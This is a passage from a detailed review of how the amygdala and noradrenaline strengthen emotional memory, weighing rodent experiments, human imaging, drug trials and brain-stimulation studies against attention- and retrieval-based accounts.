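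The amygdala's route to the hippocampus is less obvious. Roesler and colleagues point out that the amygdala sends no direct fibres to the dorsal hippocampus, the part that matters most for spatial memory. Recent experiments that control particular fibres with light suggest that the amygdala acts through the medial entorhinal cortex, one of the main inputs to the hippocampus, and that the effect depends on how fast those fibres fire.

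Paz, Pelletier and colleagues (2006), in *Emotional enhancement of memory via amygdala-driven facilitation of rhinal interactions*, recorded brain activity while animals learned which signals predicted a reward. After an unexpected reward, activity in the basolateral amygdala made it easier for signals to pass from the perirhinal to the entorhinal cortex, a route from the rest of the cortex towards the hippocampus. The effect faded as the animals learned to expect the reward, as would be expected if the amygdala's influence followed a positive prediction error. However, the size of an unexpected reward is hard to separate from its emotional impact.

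### How the synapses may change

Noradrenaline spreads widely, but it may strengthen some memories selectively, because it seems to make synapses that are already active easier to change. This would favour whatever the animal has just experienced. The evidence comes from studies of long-term potentiation, a lasting increase in how strongly one neuron excites another after the two have been active together. In work that Tully and Bolshakov review, noradrenaline produced potentiation in the hippocampus when researchers paired it with mild electrical stimulation, but not when they applied it alone.

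Potentiation has an early phase, which fades, and a late phase, which requires new proteins. In one experiment on anaesthetised rats, stimulating the basolateral amygdala had little effect on hippocampal potentiation at one hour but helped it last longer. This could explain why arousal sometimes has little effect on an immediate memory test and a larger effect a day later.

Researchers often use the protein Arc as a marker of this process, because neurons make it when they are active and it helps to stabilise changed synapses. When researchers infuse clenbuterol, a drug that activates beta-receptors, into the basolateral amygdala after training, Arc levels rise in the hippocampus. *Memory-Enhancing Intra-Basolateral Amygdala Infusions of Clenbuterol Increase Arc and Camkiiα Protein Expression* reports a similar rise in part of the anterior cingulate cortex.

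In *Possible Role of Dopamine in the Enhancement of Intrahippocampal Arc Protein Expression*, Peshev, Atanasova and colleagues (2026) asked whether the effect also needs dopamine, which the brain releases in new surroundings. They trained rats to notice where objects were in an unfamiliar arena, then infused clenbuterol. An hour later, more cells in several parts of the hippocampus contained Arc. The rise was much smaller in most of those parts when rats had first received a drug that blocks one family of dopamine receptors. The blocker reached the whole body, and no group received it alone, so the experiment can't show where dopamine acted or whether the blocker lowers Arc by itself.

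When Peshev and colleagues tested 26 rats a day later, those given clenbuterol remembered no better than the controls. The team suspects this was because the unfamiliar arena made the rats anxious. Whatever the reason, a rise in Arc evidently doesn't guarantee a better memory, so studies that measure only Arc can't establish that one has formed.

Brain rhythms may also matter. Gamma waves are fast fluctuations in the electrical activity of groups of neurons, at roughly 30 to 110 cycles a second. Kanta, Pare and Headley (2019), in *Closed-loop control of gamma oscillations in the amygdala demonstrates their role*, found that gamma in the basolateral amygdala rose after inhibitory avoidance training, and rose more in the rats that remembered the shock better two days later. They then taught rats which of five sand wells held food. For the next hour, a computer tracked each rat's gamma waves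 and fired pulses of light at neurons the team had made light-sensitive. Pulses timed to one point in the wave strengthened gamma and improved later memory, while pulses at the opposite point weakened gamma and impaired memory.

This is better evidence than the correlation from the avoidance task because the team could both improve and impair memory. However, they tested memory after only an hour, and the natural rise in gamma after the food task did not predict how well a rat remembered.

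### Strengthening memory for a single object

Drugs act for many minutes, so they may strengthen memory of everything an animal learned in a session, whereas an arousing moment in ordinary life lasts seconds. *Amygdala Stimulation Enhances Memory for Specific Events by Modulating the Hippocampus* (Bass, 2014) describes experiments that tested whether the amygdala can selectively strengthen memory of such brief events. Nine rats ran laps on a circular track and stopped to explore objects along the way. Just after a rat turned away from certain objects, an experimenter stimulated its basolateral amygdala for one second with a very weak current. The rats showed no sign of distress.

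The memory score was the time rats spent on a new object divided by their total time on the new and repeated objects, so 0.5 means no memory. On a test about 72 minutes after the rats first saw the objects, stimulation made no difference (0.64 with it and 0.63 without). After a day, the rats still remembered the objects followed by stimulation (0.67) but had forgotten the others (0.51). In another session, the experimenters pressed the trigger with the current disconnected, and the rats showed no benefit.

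Stimulating a rat's amygdala just after it explores an object is much like attaching a weight to that experience. The rats saw objects with and without stimulation in the same session, so a general rise in alertness can't explain why they remembered only the objects followed by stimulation. Stimulation also didn't make an object more attractive or frightening, since the rats explored both kinds for about the same time on the first test. *Direct electrical stimulation of the human amygdala enhances recognition memory for objects* reports a similar benefit in patients.

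When Bass silenced the hippocampus before the rats saw the objects, stimulating the amygdala no longer improved their memory. Recordings showed that the stimulation hardly changed how often hippocampal neurons fired, but it synchronised their firing with a gamma rhythm. Synapses tend to strengthen when one neuron fires just before another, so this timing could help store the memory. But the stimulation was pulsed at 50 cycles a second, which is within the gamma range, so the hippocampus may simply have followed the pulses. Ahlgrim and Manns (2019), in *Optogenetic Stimulation of the Basolateral Amygdala Increased Theta-Modulated Gamma Oscillations*, used light instead of current and found an increase in hippocampal gamma that rose and fell with theta, a slower rhythm of about eight cycles a second. Earlier researchers had linked this combination to good memory.

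### The hours after learning

The amygdala may also strengthen a new memory by reducing activity in other regions. The anterior insula, a fold of cortex that helps direct attention to important events, initially becomes more active when something arousing happens. In *Basolateral amygdala activation enhances object recognition memory by inhibiting anterior insular cortex*, Chen, Song and colleagues (2022) infused noradrenaline into rats' basolateral amygdalas after a short session with new objects. Unlike untreated rats, these rats remembered the objects a day later. An hour after training, a marker of neuronal activity was lower in their anterior insula but unchanged in the posterior insula, which receives few fibres from the basolateral amygdala.

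Inhibiting the anterior insula directly was enough to improve memory. Chen and colleagues suggest that suppressing this region keeps attention from turning to new events that would interfere with consolidation. But ten minutes of training without any drug also produced a lasting memory without lowering the marker, so the suppression isn't necessary.

The amygdala also strengthens memories during sleep. In *Amygdalo-cortical dialogue underlies memory enhancement by emotional association* (2025), Saito and colleagues studied male mice that explored a smooth floor. Mice that had met a female on that floor remembered it for at least four days, according to *Positive emotions plus deep sleep equals longer-lasting perceptual memories* (2025), a release from RIKEN, the team's institute. During non-REM sleep, the mice's amygdala and cortex repeated their joint activity from learning, and did so more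 after the encounter. Blocking signals from the amygdala to the cortex during non-REM sleep eliminated the memory improvement, but blocking them during REM sleep had no effect.

This reactivation resembles experience replay, with the emotional event replayed more often. It also conflicts with the hint from human studies that REM sleep favours emotional memory, although those studies mostly used unpleasant pictures and this one used a pleasant encounter. According to RIKEN, mice in the neutral condition showed that they remembered the smooth floor by exploring a grooved one instead, whereas mice that had met a female returned to the smooth floor. To return, a mouse must like the floor as well as recognise it, so the test didn't measure quite the same thing in the two groups.

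Noradrenaline may affect how detailed a memory remains, as well as how long it lasts. Over time, memories usually lose detail and depend less on the hippocampus. *Posttraining noradrenergic stimulation maintains hippocampal engram reactivation and episodic-like specificity* cites work in which activating rats' basolateral amygdala with noradrenaline after training kept memories specific and dependent on the hippocampus as they aged.

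### Why a larger dose can be worse

A moderate dose of noradrenaline often helps memory more than a small or large one, a relation known as an inverted U. Barsegyan and colleagues' experiment shows part of this curve. Of three doses, only the smallest, 0.3 micrograms, gave significantly better scores than saline. Rats given 1.0 microgram still preferred the misplaced object, but rats given 3.0 micrograms showed no reliable preference. Because the saline rats already scored about zero, the experiment could show that a high dose stops helping, but not that it impairs memory.

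In other experiments described by McGaugh and colleagues, a low dose of noradrenaline in the amygdala improved memory but a high dose impaired it. Cutting the stria terminalis blocked both effects, so the impairment depends on the amygdala's connections with other regions and not just on local damage. The two doses may have opposite effects because noradrenaline acts on several kinds of receptor. Tully and Bolshakov note that in the basal nucleus of the amygdala, beta-receptors strengthen incoming signals and alpha-2 receptors weaken them.

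The best dose varies by task. In Power, Thal and McGaugh's rats, 1.0 microgram improved memory for a shock, but Barsegyan and colleagues found no significant benefit over saline from the same dose after quiet exploration. Differences in method may be responsible, but the results don't fit a simple rule that adds the drug to the animal's own arousal. Under that rule, the best dose would be lower after a shock, when the amygdala is already releasing noradrenaline, than after exploration.

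### Fear memories and routes around the amygdala

The amygdala probably stores some memories as well. A rat that hears a tone before a shock learns to freeze at the tone. Tully and Bolshakov review evidence that this learning involves long-term potentiation in the lateral nucleus, part of the basolateral amygdala, at synapses that carry signals about the sound. The same region may therefore hold the association between tone and shock and also strengthen the hippocampus's memory of where the shock happened. In 2002, McGaugh and colleagues still considered it unresolved whether the amygdala stores the memory trace of fear conditioning.

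Noradrenaline may be less important for conditioned fear than for the other memories. Mice that lacked a gene needed to make noradrenaline still formed normal long-term fear memories after a single trial. In another study, giving rats propranolol after training didn't impair their fear memories. Tully and Bolshakov suggest that the mice may have compensated as they developed, and that the dose of propranolol may have been too low.

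Some researchers think the amygdala's main job is to store memories, and that modulating memories stored elsewhere is a by-product. McDonald, Hong and colleagues (2023), in *Peripherally-administered amphetamine induces plasticity in medial prefrontal cortex and nucleus accumbens*, gave rats amphetamine once a day for ten days. The drug normally makes neurons in the prefrontal cortex and nucleus accumbens grow more branches. A month later, neurons in rats with large amygdala lesions had also grown more branches, which suggests that the drug does not cause this growth through the amygdala.

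The experiment had only two or three rats in each group, and the team counted each half of the brain as a separate subject, which makes the results look more certain than they are. Repeated injections of a stimulant also differ from a single arousing event, and the team measured branches rather than memory. Amphetamine enters the brain and can act directly on many regions, so it may not need the amygdala in the way that adrenaline seems to.

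Earlier work by the same group challenges the modulation account more directly. McDonald and colleagues describe rats with large amygdala lesions that were poor at learning to fear a place, but still benefited from treatment given after training on a navigation task that depends on the hippocampus. The locus coeruleus sends fibres straight to the hippocampus, which is one possible route around the amygdala. The modulation account is compatible with such routes unless it requires everything that strengthens a memory after learning to act through the amygdala.

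## What shows that the amygdala does this in people?

Researchers can't infuse noradrenaline into a healthy person's amygdala, so they have scanned volunteers looking at emotional pictures, given them drugs that block noradrenaline's effects, tested patients with amygdala damage, and stimulated the amygdala through electrodes implanted to locate epileptic seizures. The review *How the amygdala affects emotional memory by altering brain network properties* (2014) describes a large body of human evidence that is consistent with the work on rodents. The human and rodent findings agree less on when the amygdala acts and which memories it strengthens.

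### Brain imaging

In 1996, Cahill and colleagues found that people whose amygdala was more active while they took in emotional material later recalled more of it. They used positron emission tomography (PET), which uses a radioactive tracer to measure average brain activity over a period. Functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI), which tracks changes in blood oxygen, can separate the response to one picture from the response to the next.

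Comparisons between people are hard to interpret. In a small fMRI study, ten people viewed negative and positive pictures and took a recognition test several months later. Those whose amygdalas responded more to the negative pictures recognised more pictures of both kinds, so they may have been more attentive or had better memories in general. A better method is to sort the pictures that each person saw in the scanner into those they later remembered and those they forgot, then compare the brain's responses to the two sets. Researchers who did this also found that a stronger amygdala response to an emotional item predicted better memory for it.

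The link between amygdala activity and memory seems to depend on arousal. Kensinger and Corkin (2004), in *Two routes to emotional memory*, found that better memory for arousing material depended on a network linking the amygdala and hippocampus, while better memory for pleasant or unpleasant material that was not arousing depended on the prefrontal cortex and hippocampus. The link may also be limited to part of a memory. In *Amygdala activity at encoding corresponds with memory vividness* (Kensinger, Addis and Atapattu, 2011), amygdala activity correlated with how vivid a memory was and with memory for only some of its details.

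If the amygdala acts mainly on consolidation, its activity should predict memory after a delay better than memory a few minutes later. *Enhanced mnemonic discrimination for emotional memories* cites several imaging studies that fit this prediction. Schümann and Sommer (2018), in *Dissociable contributions of the amygdala to the immediate and delayed effects*, tested it directly in 70 women. Each woman saw 80 negative and 80 neutral scenes in the scanner. She took a recognition test on half of them a few minutes after leaving the scanner, and on the other half about 24 hours later. In the first test, average recognition sensitivity (*d′*) was 2.78 for negative scenes and 2.42 for neutral ones. A day later it was 1.91 and 1.38, so the advantage for negative scenes had grown.

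Amygdala activity tracked both the immediate and the delayed advantage. It did so on both sides of the brain for the immediate advantage, but only on the left for the delayed one, partly at the border with the hippocampus. For the delayed advantage, the left amygdala's activity was also more closely coupled with the hippocampus, as the modulation account would predict. But when Schümann and Sommer directly compared activity linked to the two advantages, they found no reliable difference anywhere in the amygdala.

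Earlier fMRI studies that Schümann and Sommer review also had conflicting results. One linked the upper part of the amygdala to the immediate advantage and the lower part to the delayed one. Another found that lasting emotional memories were associated with closer coupling between the amygdala and a neighbouring region, but not with more amygdala activity. A third found no link between the amygdala and either advantage. The question is hard to settle partly because researchers can test memory for each picture only once, since the first test would affect the second, so they can't pick out the pictures that benefited only from consolidation.

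The women had taken a similar test about three and a half years earlier, so Schümann and Sommer could check how stable the emotional advantage is. Women who remembered more the first time tended to remember more the second time, with correlations of 0.39 to 0.59. But a woman's immediate advantage in the first study did not predict her immediate advantage in the second (−0.01), and the delayed advantage was only weakly correlated between the two studies (0.23). Scores this unreliable would barely correlate with each other even if the immediate and delayed advantages had the same causes. This weakens the argument, which Schümann and Sommer also made from their study of 690 people, that the two advantages must have partly separate causes because they barely correlate.

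### Blocking noradrenaline

Drug studies can test whether amygdala activity causes better memory. Imaging can't, because an alarming picture might activate the amygdala and separately improve memory. Barsegyan and colleagues cite studies in which propranolol, the beta-blocker that prevents adrenaline from improving memory in rats, reduced the human amygdala's response to arousing material. Reboxetine, which raises noradrenaline levels, increased that response.

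In the best-known drug experiment, from 1994, Cahill, Prins, Weber and McGaugh gave healthy young adults 40 milligrams of propranolol or a placebo before showing them slides that illustrated a short story. Some heard an emotionally arousing story and others a closely matched neutral one. Propranolol impaired people's later memory of the arousing story but not of the neutral one. The researchers reported that the drug had not dulled people's emotional reactions, and that sedation or poor attention could not explain the result.

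Cahill was also on a team that failed to repeat that result. O'Carroll, Drysdale and colleagues (1999), in *Memory for emotional material*, showed the same slides with the arousing story to 36 healthy young adults. One group took 40 milligrams of propranolol, another took nadolol, a beta-blocker that does not cross into the brain, and the third took a placebo. Only propranolol should impair memory if noradrenaline acts on receptors in the brain, but both drugs should if the effect depends on receptors elsewhere in the body. Both drugs lowered blood pressure, so the doses were active. But a week later all three groups remembered the emotional middle part of the story better than the rest, and neither drug made a difference.

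This experiment was too small to settle the question. With about 12 people in each group, it had an 80% chance of detecting a difference only if that difference was very large, around 1.2 standard deviations. It does suggest that this dose of propranolol does not eliminate the emotional memory advantage. Later trials disagreed. Olivera Figueroa, Lonergan and Brunet searched for randomised trials published between 1994 and 2011 and described the findings as "incongruent" in *The role of propranolol in reducing emotional memory consolidation and reconsolidation*.

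People in the 1994 experiment took propranolol before watching the slides, so it was in their bodies both during the slides and afterwards. Treatments given after learning are better evidence about consolidation, as they are in rats. The Association for Psychological Science's *‘Significance and Remembrance’ Revisited* cites experiments in which people remembered more if they received adrenaline, or held an arm in ice water, after learning. In another, students who watched an arousing video after a lecture did better in a later exam. In a further experiment, older adults exercised briefly after viewing emotional pictures, which raised a salivary marker of noradrenaline and improved their memory of the pictures.

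Noradrenaline may also matter during retrieval. Bownds (2010), in *blocking emotions of old memories*, quotes a report that propranolol given at retrieval removed the memory advantage for emotional items, and that the advantage was still absent the next day, without the drug. In another experiment, propranolol weakened people's sense of recollection a day later when given before learning, but not when given before the test. The two experiments measured different aspects of memory, so both results could be right. Because propranolol reaches the whole brain and body, these experiments can't show that its effects on memory arise in the amygdala.

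### Patients with amygdala damage

Studies of people with amygdala damage give better evidence about the amygdala in particular. In *Direct electrical stimulation of the amygdala enhances declarative memory in humans*, Inman, Manns and colleagues (2018) summarise earlier work on patients with damage on both sides. These patients generally had good memories but, unlike healthy people, typically remembered emotional words, pictures and stories no better than neutral ones. Similarly, rats with lesions of the basolateral amygdala can still learn, but stress hormones no longer strengthen their memories.

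Such patients are rare. According to *Memory and Self*, amygdala damage usually results from encephalitis, an inflammation of the brain that harms other regions too. The main exception is Urbach-Wiethe disease, a hereditary skin disorder that often leads to calcium deposits in both amygdalas by adulthood. Symptoms vary widely even among people with this disease.

People with selective amygdala damage also have trouble identifying what is socially or emotionally significant. A patient who doesn't find a story alarming may lack the usual memory advantage for emotional material because they were less aroused or paid less attention. Lesion studies can't distinguish this from a failure of consolidation, because the damage is present during learning, storage and testing. Researchers can narrow the possibilities by testing patients soon after learning and again later, since a consolidation failure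 should mainly affect the later test.

Alzheimer's disease damages the amygdala and hippocampus, among other regions, but some patients still remember emotional material better than neutral material. In *Distinct neural systems underlying reduced emotional enhancement for positive and negative stimuli*, people with early Alzheimer's disease recalled emotional words better than neutral ones, by about as much as healthy people did. Recall still depended partly on the amygdala. On the immediate test, a better-preserved left amygdala was associated with better recall of both positive and negative words. After a delay, the left amygdala was linked to recall of positive words and the right to recall of negative ones.

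Other studies of the disease disagree. *Impaired emotional autobiographical memory associated with right amygdalar-hippocampal atrophy in Alzheimer’s disease* lists four experiments in which patients kept the advantage, four in which they did not, and one in which the result differed between pictures and words. The memories of the Kobe earthquake also suggest that some patients keep the advantage for very intense events.

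These cases count against the stronger claim that people need an intact amygdala for any emotional memory advantage, but they don't refute the modulation account. The patients probably had some working amygdala tissue left, and tests with words may rely partly on the prefrontal route that Kensinger and Corkin described.

### Stimulating the amygdala

Inman and colleagues tested whether activating the amygdala is enough to improve memory. Their 14 patients had epilepsy that drugs could not control, and surgeons had implanted electrodes to find where the seizures began. Each patient viewed 160 pictures of neutral objects for three seconds each, and judged whether each object belonged indoors or outdoors. For a randomly chosen half of the pictures, the team stimulated the amygdala for one second at 0.5 milliamps as the picture disappeared. The current came in eight bursts of four pulses, a pattern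 copied from the rat experiments that Bass describes.

The next day, average *d′* was 1.60 for objects followed by stimulation and 1.37 for the others. At these scores, a patient who wrongly calls 16% of new objects "old" would recognise about 73% of the first kind and 64% of the second. Response bias can't explain the gap, because the team mixed both kinds with the same new objects in a single test. Hormones in the blood act too slowly to explain it, since patients saw the two kinds only seconds apart.

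In a test immediately after the pictures, *d′* was 2.68 with stimulation and 2.55 without, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Inman and colleagues take the delayed benefit as support for an effect on consolidation, which would also match the results in rats. But the high immediate scores left little room for improvement, and the immediate gain of 0.13 is not clearly different from the delayed gain of 0.23.

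After the next-day test, the team gave each patient ten trials with the current on and ten with it off, and all 14 reported no emotional response or other feeling on any trial. In seven patients, similar stimulation also caused no detectable change in bodily signs of arousal. This matters because a sudden feeling of fear could have improved memory by making patients think about an object for longer, without directly affecting storage. Stimulating the amygdala can therefore improve memory without the person feeling any emotion. The stimulation may still have had unconscious emotional effects, and the amygdala may behave differently when a real event activates it.

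Hollearn, Blanpain and colleagues (2023) enlarged the sample to 31 patients. On average, stimulation again improved memory a day later but not immediately. The side of the brain stimulated, the duration and the exact timing relative to the picture made no clear difference. In *Neuroscientists find individual differences in memory response to amygdala stimulation*, Dolan (2025) reports that some patients remembered stimulated objects much better, others showed no change and a few did worse. Among the first 14 patients, those with the weakest memories had tended to gain most, but in the larger group, patients with weak memories were more likely to show a strong effect in either direction.

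Some of this variation is probably noise. Each patient's next-day score in the original experiment came from 40 stimulated and 40 unstimulated objects. With so few objects, chance alone would typically shift the difference in *d′* by about 0.3, which is more than the average benefit. So a few patients would seem to remember worse with stimulation even if it helped everyone equally.

A third group of patients showed no benefit on average. Campbell, Cowan and colleagues (2025), in *Human single-neuron activity is modulated by intracranial theta burst stimulation*, used much the same task with 23 patients in 30 sessions. Patients recognised 75.0% of the pictures followed by stimulation and 75.7% of the others. *d′* rose by more than 0.5 in 37% of sessions and fell by more than 0.5 in 20%. These sessions had at least 80 stimulated pictures, so chance alone should seldom produce changes that large.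 Stimulation may therefore have helped some patients and harmed others.

Campbell and colleagues also recorded individual neurons. Stimulation changed the firing of about 30% of them, in the hippocampus and elsewhere, compared with 15% on trials with only a picture. These changes did not predict whether a patient's memory improved. The stimulation evidently reached other brain regions, but the experiment could not show whether or how those regions stored memories better.

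### Objects and scenes

The results may be mixed partly because stimulation helps only some kinds of memory. In *Direct electrical stimulation of the human amygdala enhances recognition memory for objects*, published in May 2026, Wahlstrom and colleagues compared memory for objects with memory for scenes. Eight patients took part in 14 sessions. In each session they saw 80 neutral objects and 80 outdoor scenes in random order, and the team gave one second of weak stimulation after half of each kind. About 22 hours later, patients tried to pick out the old pictures from an equal number of new ones.

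Stimulation raised *d′* by 0.23 for objects, the same gain as in the 2018 experiment. For scenes, it changed *d′* by −0.04, which is indistinguishable from zero. Again, no patient reported an emotional response, and the patients as a group could not reliably tell real stimulation from sham.

A clear effect on objects and no clear effect on scenes do not by themselves show that the two effects differ. The effect on scenes might just be too uncertain to detect. The relevant quantity is the difference between the two gains:

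0.23 − (−0.04) = 0.27

The standard test for an interaction, here a difference in how stimulation affected the two kinds of picture, gave *p* = 0.21. This means that if stimulation affected both kinds equally, a difference at least this large would turn up about one time in five. By convention, researchers want a figure below one in twenty. Wahlstrom and colleagues then calculated the gain from stimulation separately for objects and scenes in every session, and a comparison of those gains gave *p* = 0.0023.

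Both tests concern the same 0.27, but they treat variation between sessions differently. Suppose one patient remembers objects well and scenes poorly, while another does the opposite. The standard test allowed for each patient's overall memory but counted this kind of difference as noise. The second test removes it by subtracting the unstimulated score from the stimulated score for the same kind of picture, which makes the test more sensitive. But an effect that is convincing under one reasonable analysis and not another needs replication, especially when it comes from eight people.

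Scenes were also harder to remember even without stimulation, perhaps because they are harder to name. Wahlstrom and colleagues argue that scores still had room to rise, and that weaker memories have tended to benefit more from stimulation. But they accept that the memories of scenes may have been too weak for stimulation to strengthen.

Anatomy might explain a selective benefit. The basolateral amygdala sends more fibres to the front of the hippocampus and the nearby perirhinal cortex, which are important for recognising objects, than to the back of the hippocampus and the parahippocampal cortex, which are more important for places. In five patients with electrodes at both ends of the hippocampus, single pulses to the amygdala produced larger responses at the front. In rodents, however, stimulating the amygdala's fibres to the medial entorhinal cortex improves spatial memory, so the benefit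 may depend on which fibres the current reaches.

All the stimulation experiments in people involve patients with epilepsy, and the research teams overlap. Wahlstrom's and Campbell's teams recruited at the same two hospitals, so some patients may have taken part in both studies. In Wahlstrom and colleagues' experiment, the suspected source of seizures included the amygdala on the stimulated side in five sessions and the hippocampus on that side in ten. Comparing each patient's memory with and without stimulation removes general differences between patients, but doesn't show that a healthy brain would respond the same way. Similar results in rats without seizures make epilepsy a less likely explanation for the benefit. Suthana, Aghajan and colleagues (2018) note in *Reporting Guidelines and Issues to Consider for Using Intracranial Brain Stimulation* that human stimulation studies of memory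 have been inconsistent in their methods and conclusions, which makes wider comparisons difficult.

If the selective benefit is real, it might help explain why people often remember an arousing object well and its surroundings poorly. But Wahlstrom and colleagues showed objects and scenes separately, so the two did not compete for attention and patients did not have to learn which object went with which scene. A more direct test would be to show people an object in front of a scene, stimulate the amygdala afterwards, and test their memory for the object, the scene and the pairing.

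## Does arousal strengthen storage, or does it change attention and retrieval?

An alarming picture activates the amygdala, but people also look at it more closely, connect it with other alarming things, and may recall it more easily when asked what they saw. Better memory for emotional material could therefore come from storage, attention or retrieval, and there is a leading theory for each.

### What each account predicts

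If the modulation account is right, the memory advantage for arousing events should be small soon after an event and grow over the following hours or days. Arousal should also be able to strengthen memories of things that happened shortly before it, as drugs do when rats receive them after training.

Mather and Sutherland's 2011 theory of arousal-biased competition is mainly about attention. Many things compete for a person's attention at once, and some have priority because they stand out or matter to what the person is doing. In this theory, arousal strengthens memory for whatever already has priority and weakens memory for the rest. A sudden bang might help a driver remember the road sign she was looking for and make her more likely to forget the shop beside it.

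The theory is verbal, but a simple formula can illustrate it:

shareᵢ = *a*ᵢ^*g* / (*a*₁^*g* + *a*₂^*g* + …)

Here *a* is each thing's priority, and *g* is 1 when the person is calm and rises with arousal. If the sign has a priority of 3 and the shop a priority of 2, the calm driver gives the sign 60% of her attention. If arousal raises *g* to 2, the sign's share rises to 9/13, or about 69%. Two things with equal priority would each get half of her attention at any level of arousal.

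*A Retrieved Context Model of the Emotional Modulation of Memory* (Talmi, Lohnas and Daw, 2019) gives retrieval a larger role. In its model, emotional items attract extra attention, which links them more strongly to the mental context in which a person encounters them. At recall, items compete for retrieval, and these stronger links favour emotional items over neutral ones. The advantage can therefore appear within minutes, and its size should depend on which items the emotional ones compete with.

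### The list-composition effect

In free recall, people remember emotional pictures clearly better than neutral ones when they study both kinds in the same list, but this advantage shrinks or disappears when each list contains only one kind. Psychologists call this the emotional list-composition effect. If arousal simply made each emotional memory stronger, the mix of pictures in a list should make little difference.

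Barnacle, Tsivilis and colleagues (2017), in *Local context influences memory for emotional stimuli but not electrophysiological markers*, measured recall and attention in the same people. Participants, who knew their memory would be tested, studied eight mixed lists of emotional and neutral pictures and eight pure lists of only one kind. Each list had 12 scored pictures, shown for two seconds each with gaps of about four seconds. After a minute of arithmetic, participants described as many pictures from the list as they could. They recalled 63% of emotional and 41% of neutral pictures from mixed lists, a difference of 22 percentage points. From pure lists they recalled 57% and 53%, a difference of 4 points.

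Most of the earlier experiments that Talmi and colleagues list show a similar pattern. In three of them, putting emotional and neutral pictures in separate lists reduced the recall advantage for emotional pictures from 25 percentage points to 14, from 12 to 5, and from 11 to 1. Much of the difference arose because people recalled fewer neutral pictures from mixed lists. In the experiment with the 25-point advantage, people recalled 56% of the emotional pictures whether the lists were mixed or separate, but they recalled 42% of the neutral pictures from separate lists and only 31% from mixed ones.

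This affects how to interpret the size of the emotional memory advantage. Amini and colleagues found a very large advantage in free recall, but their participants had to recall emotional and neutral pictures in the same test, so competition between the two kinds may have contributed to it. Competition could also help explain why Yin and colleagues found a clear advantage in free recall and almost none in recognition, since participants in a recognition test are shown each item and don't have to search their memory for it.

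Two experiments suggest that attention does not explain the effect. If people neglected neutral pictures shown among emotional ones, but not in a list of their own, the gap in attention between emotional and neutral pictures would be larger in mixed lists. Barnacle and colleagues recorded electrical activity from the scalp during learning and examined three signals that grow when people attend to something emotional. All three were larger for emotional pictures, but by about the same amount in mixed and pure lists. In an earlier experiment, people responded to tones while looking at pictures. Emotional pictures interfered with the tone task more than neutral ones did, and again the type of list made no difference.

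The scalp recordings came from only 22 people, too few to rule out a modest difference in attention. In another recording study, Watts and colleagues (2014) found that brain activity during learning was less closely related to later recall of neutral pictures when the pictures were in mixed lists. They took this to mean that people had encoded those pictures less well. It could also mean that recall depended more on what happened at the test.

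The results also don't rule out arousal-biased competition between things that people see together or in quick succession. Earlier experiments with words suggested that neighbouring items compete directly for attention only when they are within about two seconds of each other, and Barnacle and colleagues used gaps twice as long. But the theory doesn't easily explain why list type matters so much when the pictures are further apart.

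The effect may not require emotion either. Bizarre items, and items that people act out instead of reading silently, also have a larger advantage in mixed lists. Emotional pictures may benefit partly from being unusual.

### How the retrieved-context model works

The model keeps a running record of recent experience, which it calls context. Each new item changes the context a little:

*c*ᵢ = *ρc*ᵢ₋₁ + *βx*ᵢ

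Here *c*ᵢ is the context after item *i*, *x*ᵢ is what that item contributes, and *β* sets how much the context changes. The factor *ρ* shrinks the old context so that the total stays the same size. Items that appear close together share much of their context. One part of the context tracks time, and another tracks whether recent items were emotional.

As each item appears, the model links it to the current context. For emotional items, it multiplies the strength of the link to the emotional part of that context by a number above 1 to represent extra attention. In the main simulation, this number is 1.25 in both mixed and pure lists.

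Recall begins with the context at the time of the test. This context activates the items through the links, and the items compete until one reaches a threshold and the model recalls it. That item brings back some of its own context, and the updated context becomes the cue for the next item.

A simplified calculation shows why stronger links help emotional items mainly in lists that also contain neutral ones. Suppose an item's chance of being recalled next is proportional to the strength of its link, which is 1.25 for emotional items and 1 for neutral ones. In a list with six of each, the strengths add up to 13.5, so each emotional item has a 9.3% chance and each neutral item a 7.4% chance. In a pure list of 12 emotional or 12 neutral items, each has an 8.3% chance because all the links are equally strong. The full model also has noise and a time limit, so strength still matters a little in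 pure lists.

Recall then amplifies the difference. When the model recalls an emotional item, the context becomes more emotional, which makes it more likely to recall other emotional items. Similarly, people tend to recall emotional items from mixed lists earlier than neutral ones, and to follow one emotional item with another. When Talmi and colleagues stopped recalled items from restoring their context in the model, it still recalled emotional items better, but the advantage was smaller.

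The model also needs the extra attention to produce an advantage for emotional items. In another simulation, emotional items formed a distinct category but had no stronger links. Recall of both emotional and neutral items then fell in mixed lists, and emotional items had no advantage.

A simpler explanation would be that people recall emotional items first, and this interferes with recalling the neutral ones. Talmi and colleagues tested this by telling one group to recall the emotional items first and another to recall the neutral items first. Emotional items had a large advantage when comparing what the two groups recalled first (*d* = 0.80), and almost the same advantage when comparing what they recalled second (*d* = 0.76), so interference from earlier recalls can't be the whole explanation.

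The model fits the overall pattern of results better than the details. It predicts that people recalling a mixed list will often move between emotional and neutral items that were close together in the list, but people did this no more often than chance. People were also more likely to recall two successive items in their original order from neutral lists than from emotional ones, whereas the model showed hardly any difference.

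Evidence that emotion can weaken memory for backgrounds and pairings is harder to reconcile with the model, because stronger links to context might be expected to improve that memory. But the model strengthens only links to the emotional part of the context, so a person could easily recall that an item was upsetting without recalling what was next to it. Talmi and colleagues acknowledge that they have not yet simulated memory for pairings.

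### Why the advantage may grow with delay

One of the main reasons to believe that arousal affects consolidation is that the memory advantage of arousing material over neutral material can grow with time. In a 1998 experiment, LaBar and Phelps asked people to recall 20 taboo words and 20 neutral words immediately and an hour later. Over the hour, healthy people forgot more of the neutral words than of the taboo words. Patients who had lost part of one temporal lobe to surgery forgot both kinds at the same rate. LaBar and Phelps concluded that arousal had strengthened consolidation of the taboo words and that the amygdala was involved.

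Talmi and colleagues' model reproduced the healthy people's results without any consolidation. They assumed that, after a delay, people find it harder to recover the temporal part of the original context, so recall depends more on meaning and emotion. Taboo words are closely related in meaning and share an emotional context, so recalling one still helps people recall the others. Unrelated neutral words depend more on when they appeared, so they lose much of that help. In the simulation, the model lost about half of the neutral items over the delay but kept the emotional ones.

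The simulation shows that an advantage for emotional memories can grow without their being stored any better, but not that this happens in people. Talmi and colleagues chose how to represent the delay knowing which result they wanted to reproduce, and they describe the simulation as a proof of concept. The model also doesn't explain why the difference in forgetting was absent in the surgical patients.

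In 2015, Yonelinas and Ritchey proposed a third explanation for slower forgetting, that emotional memories suffer less interference because emotional experiences are less common. Someone who parks in the same garage every day has many similar memories to confuse, but perhaps only one of finding the car on fire. On this view, arousal at the time of the event slows forgetting without changing consolidation. A wider gap between emotional and neutral memories on a later test fits all three explanations, so researchers need other evidence to choose between them.

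### What happens to neighbouring items

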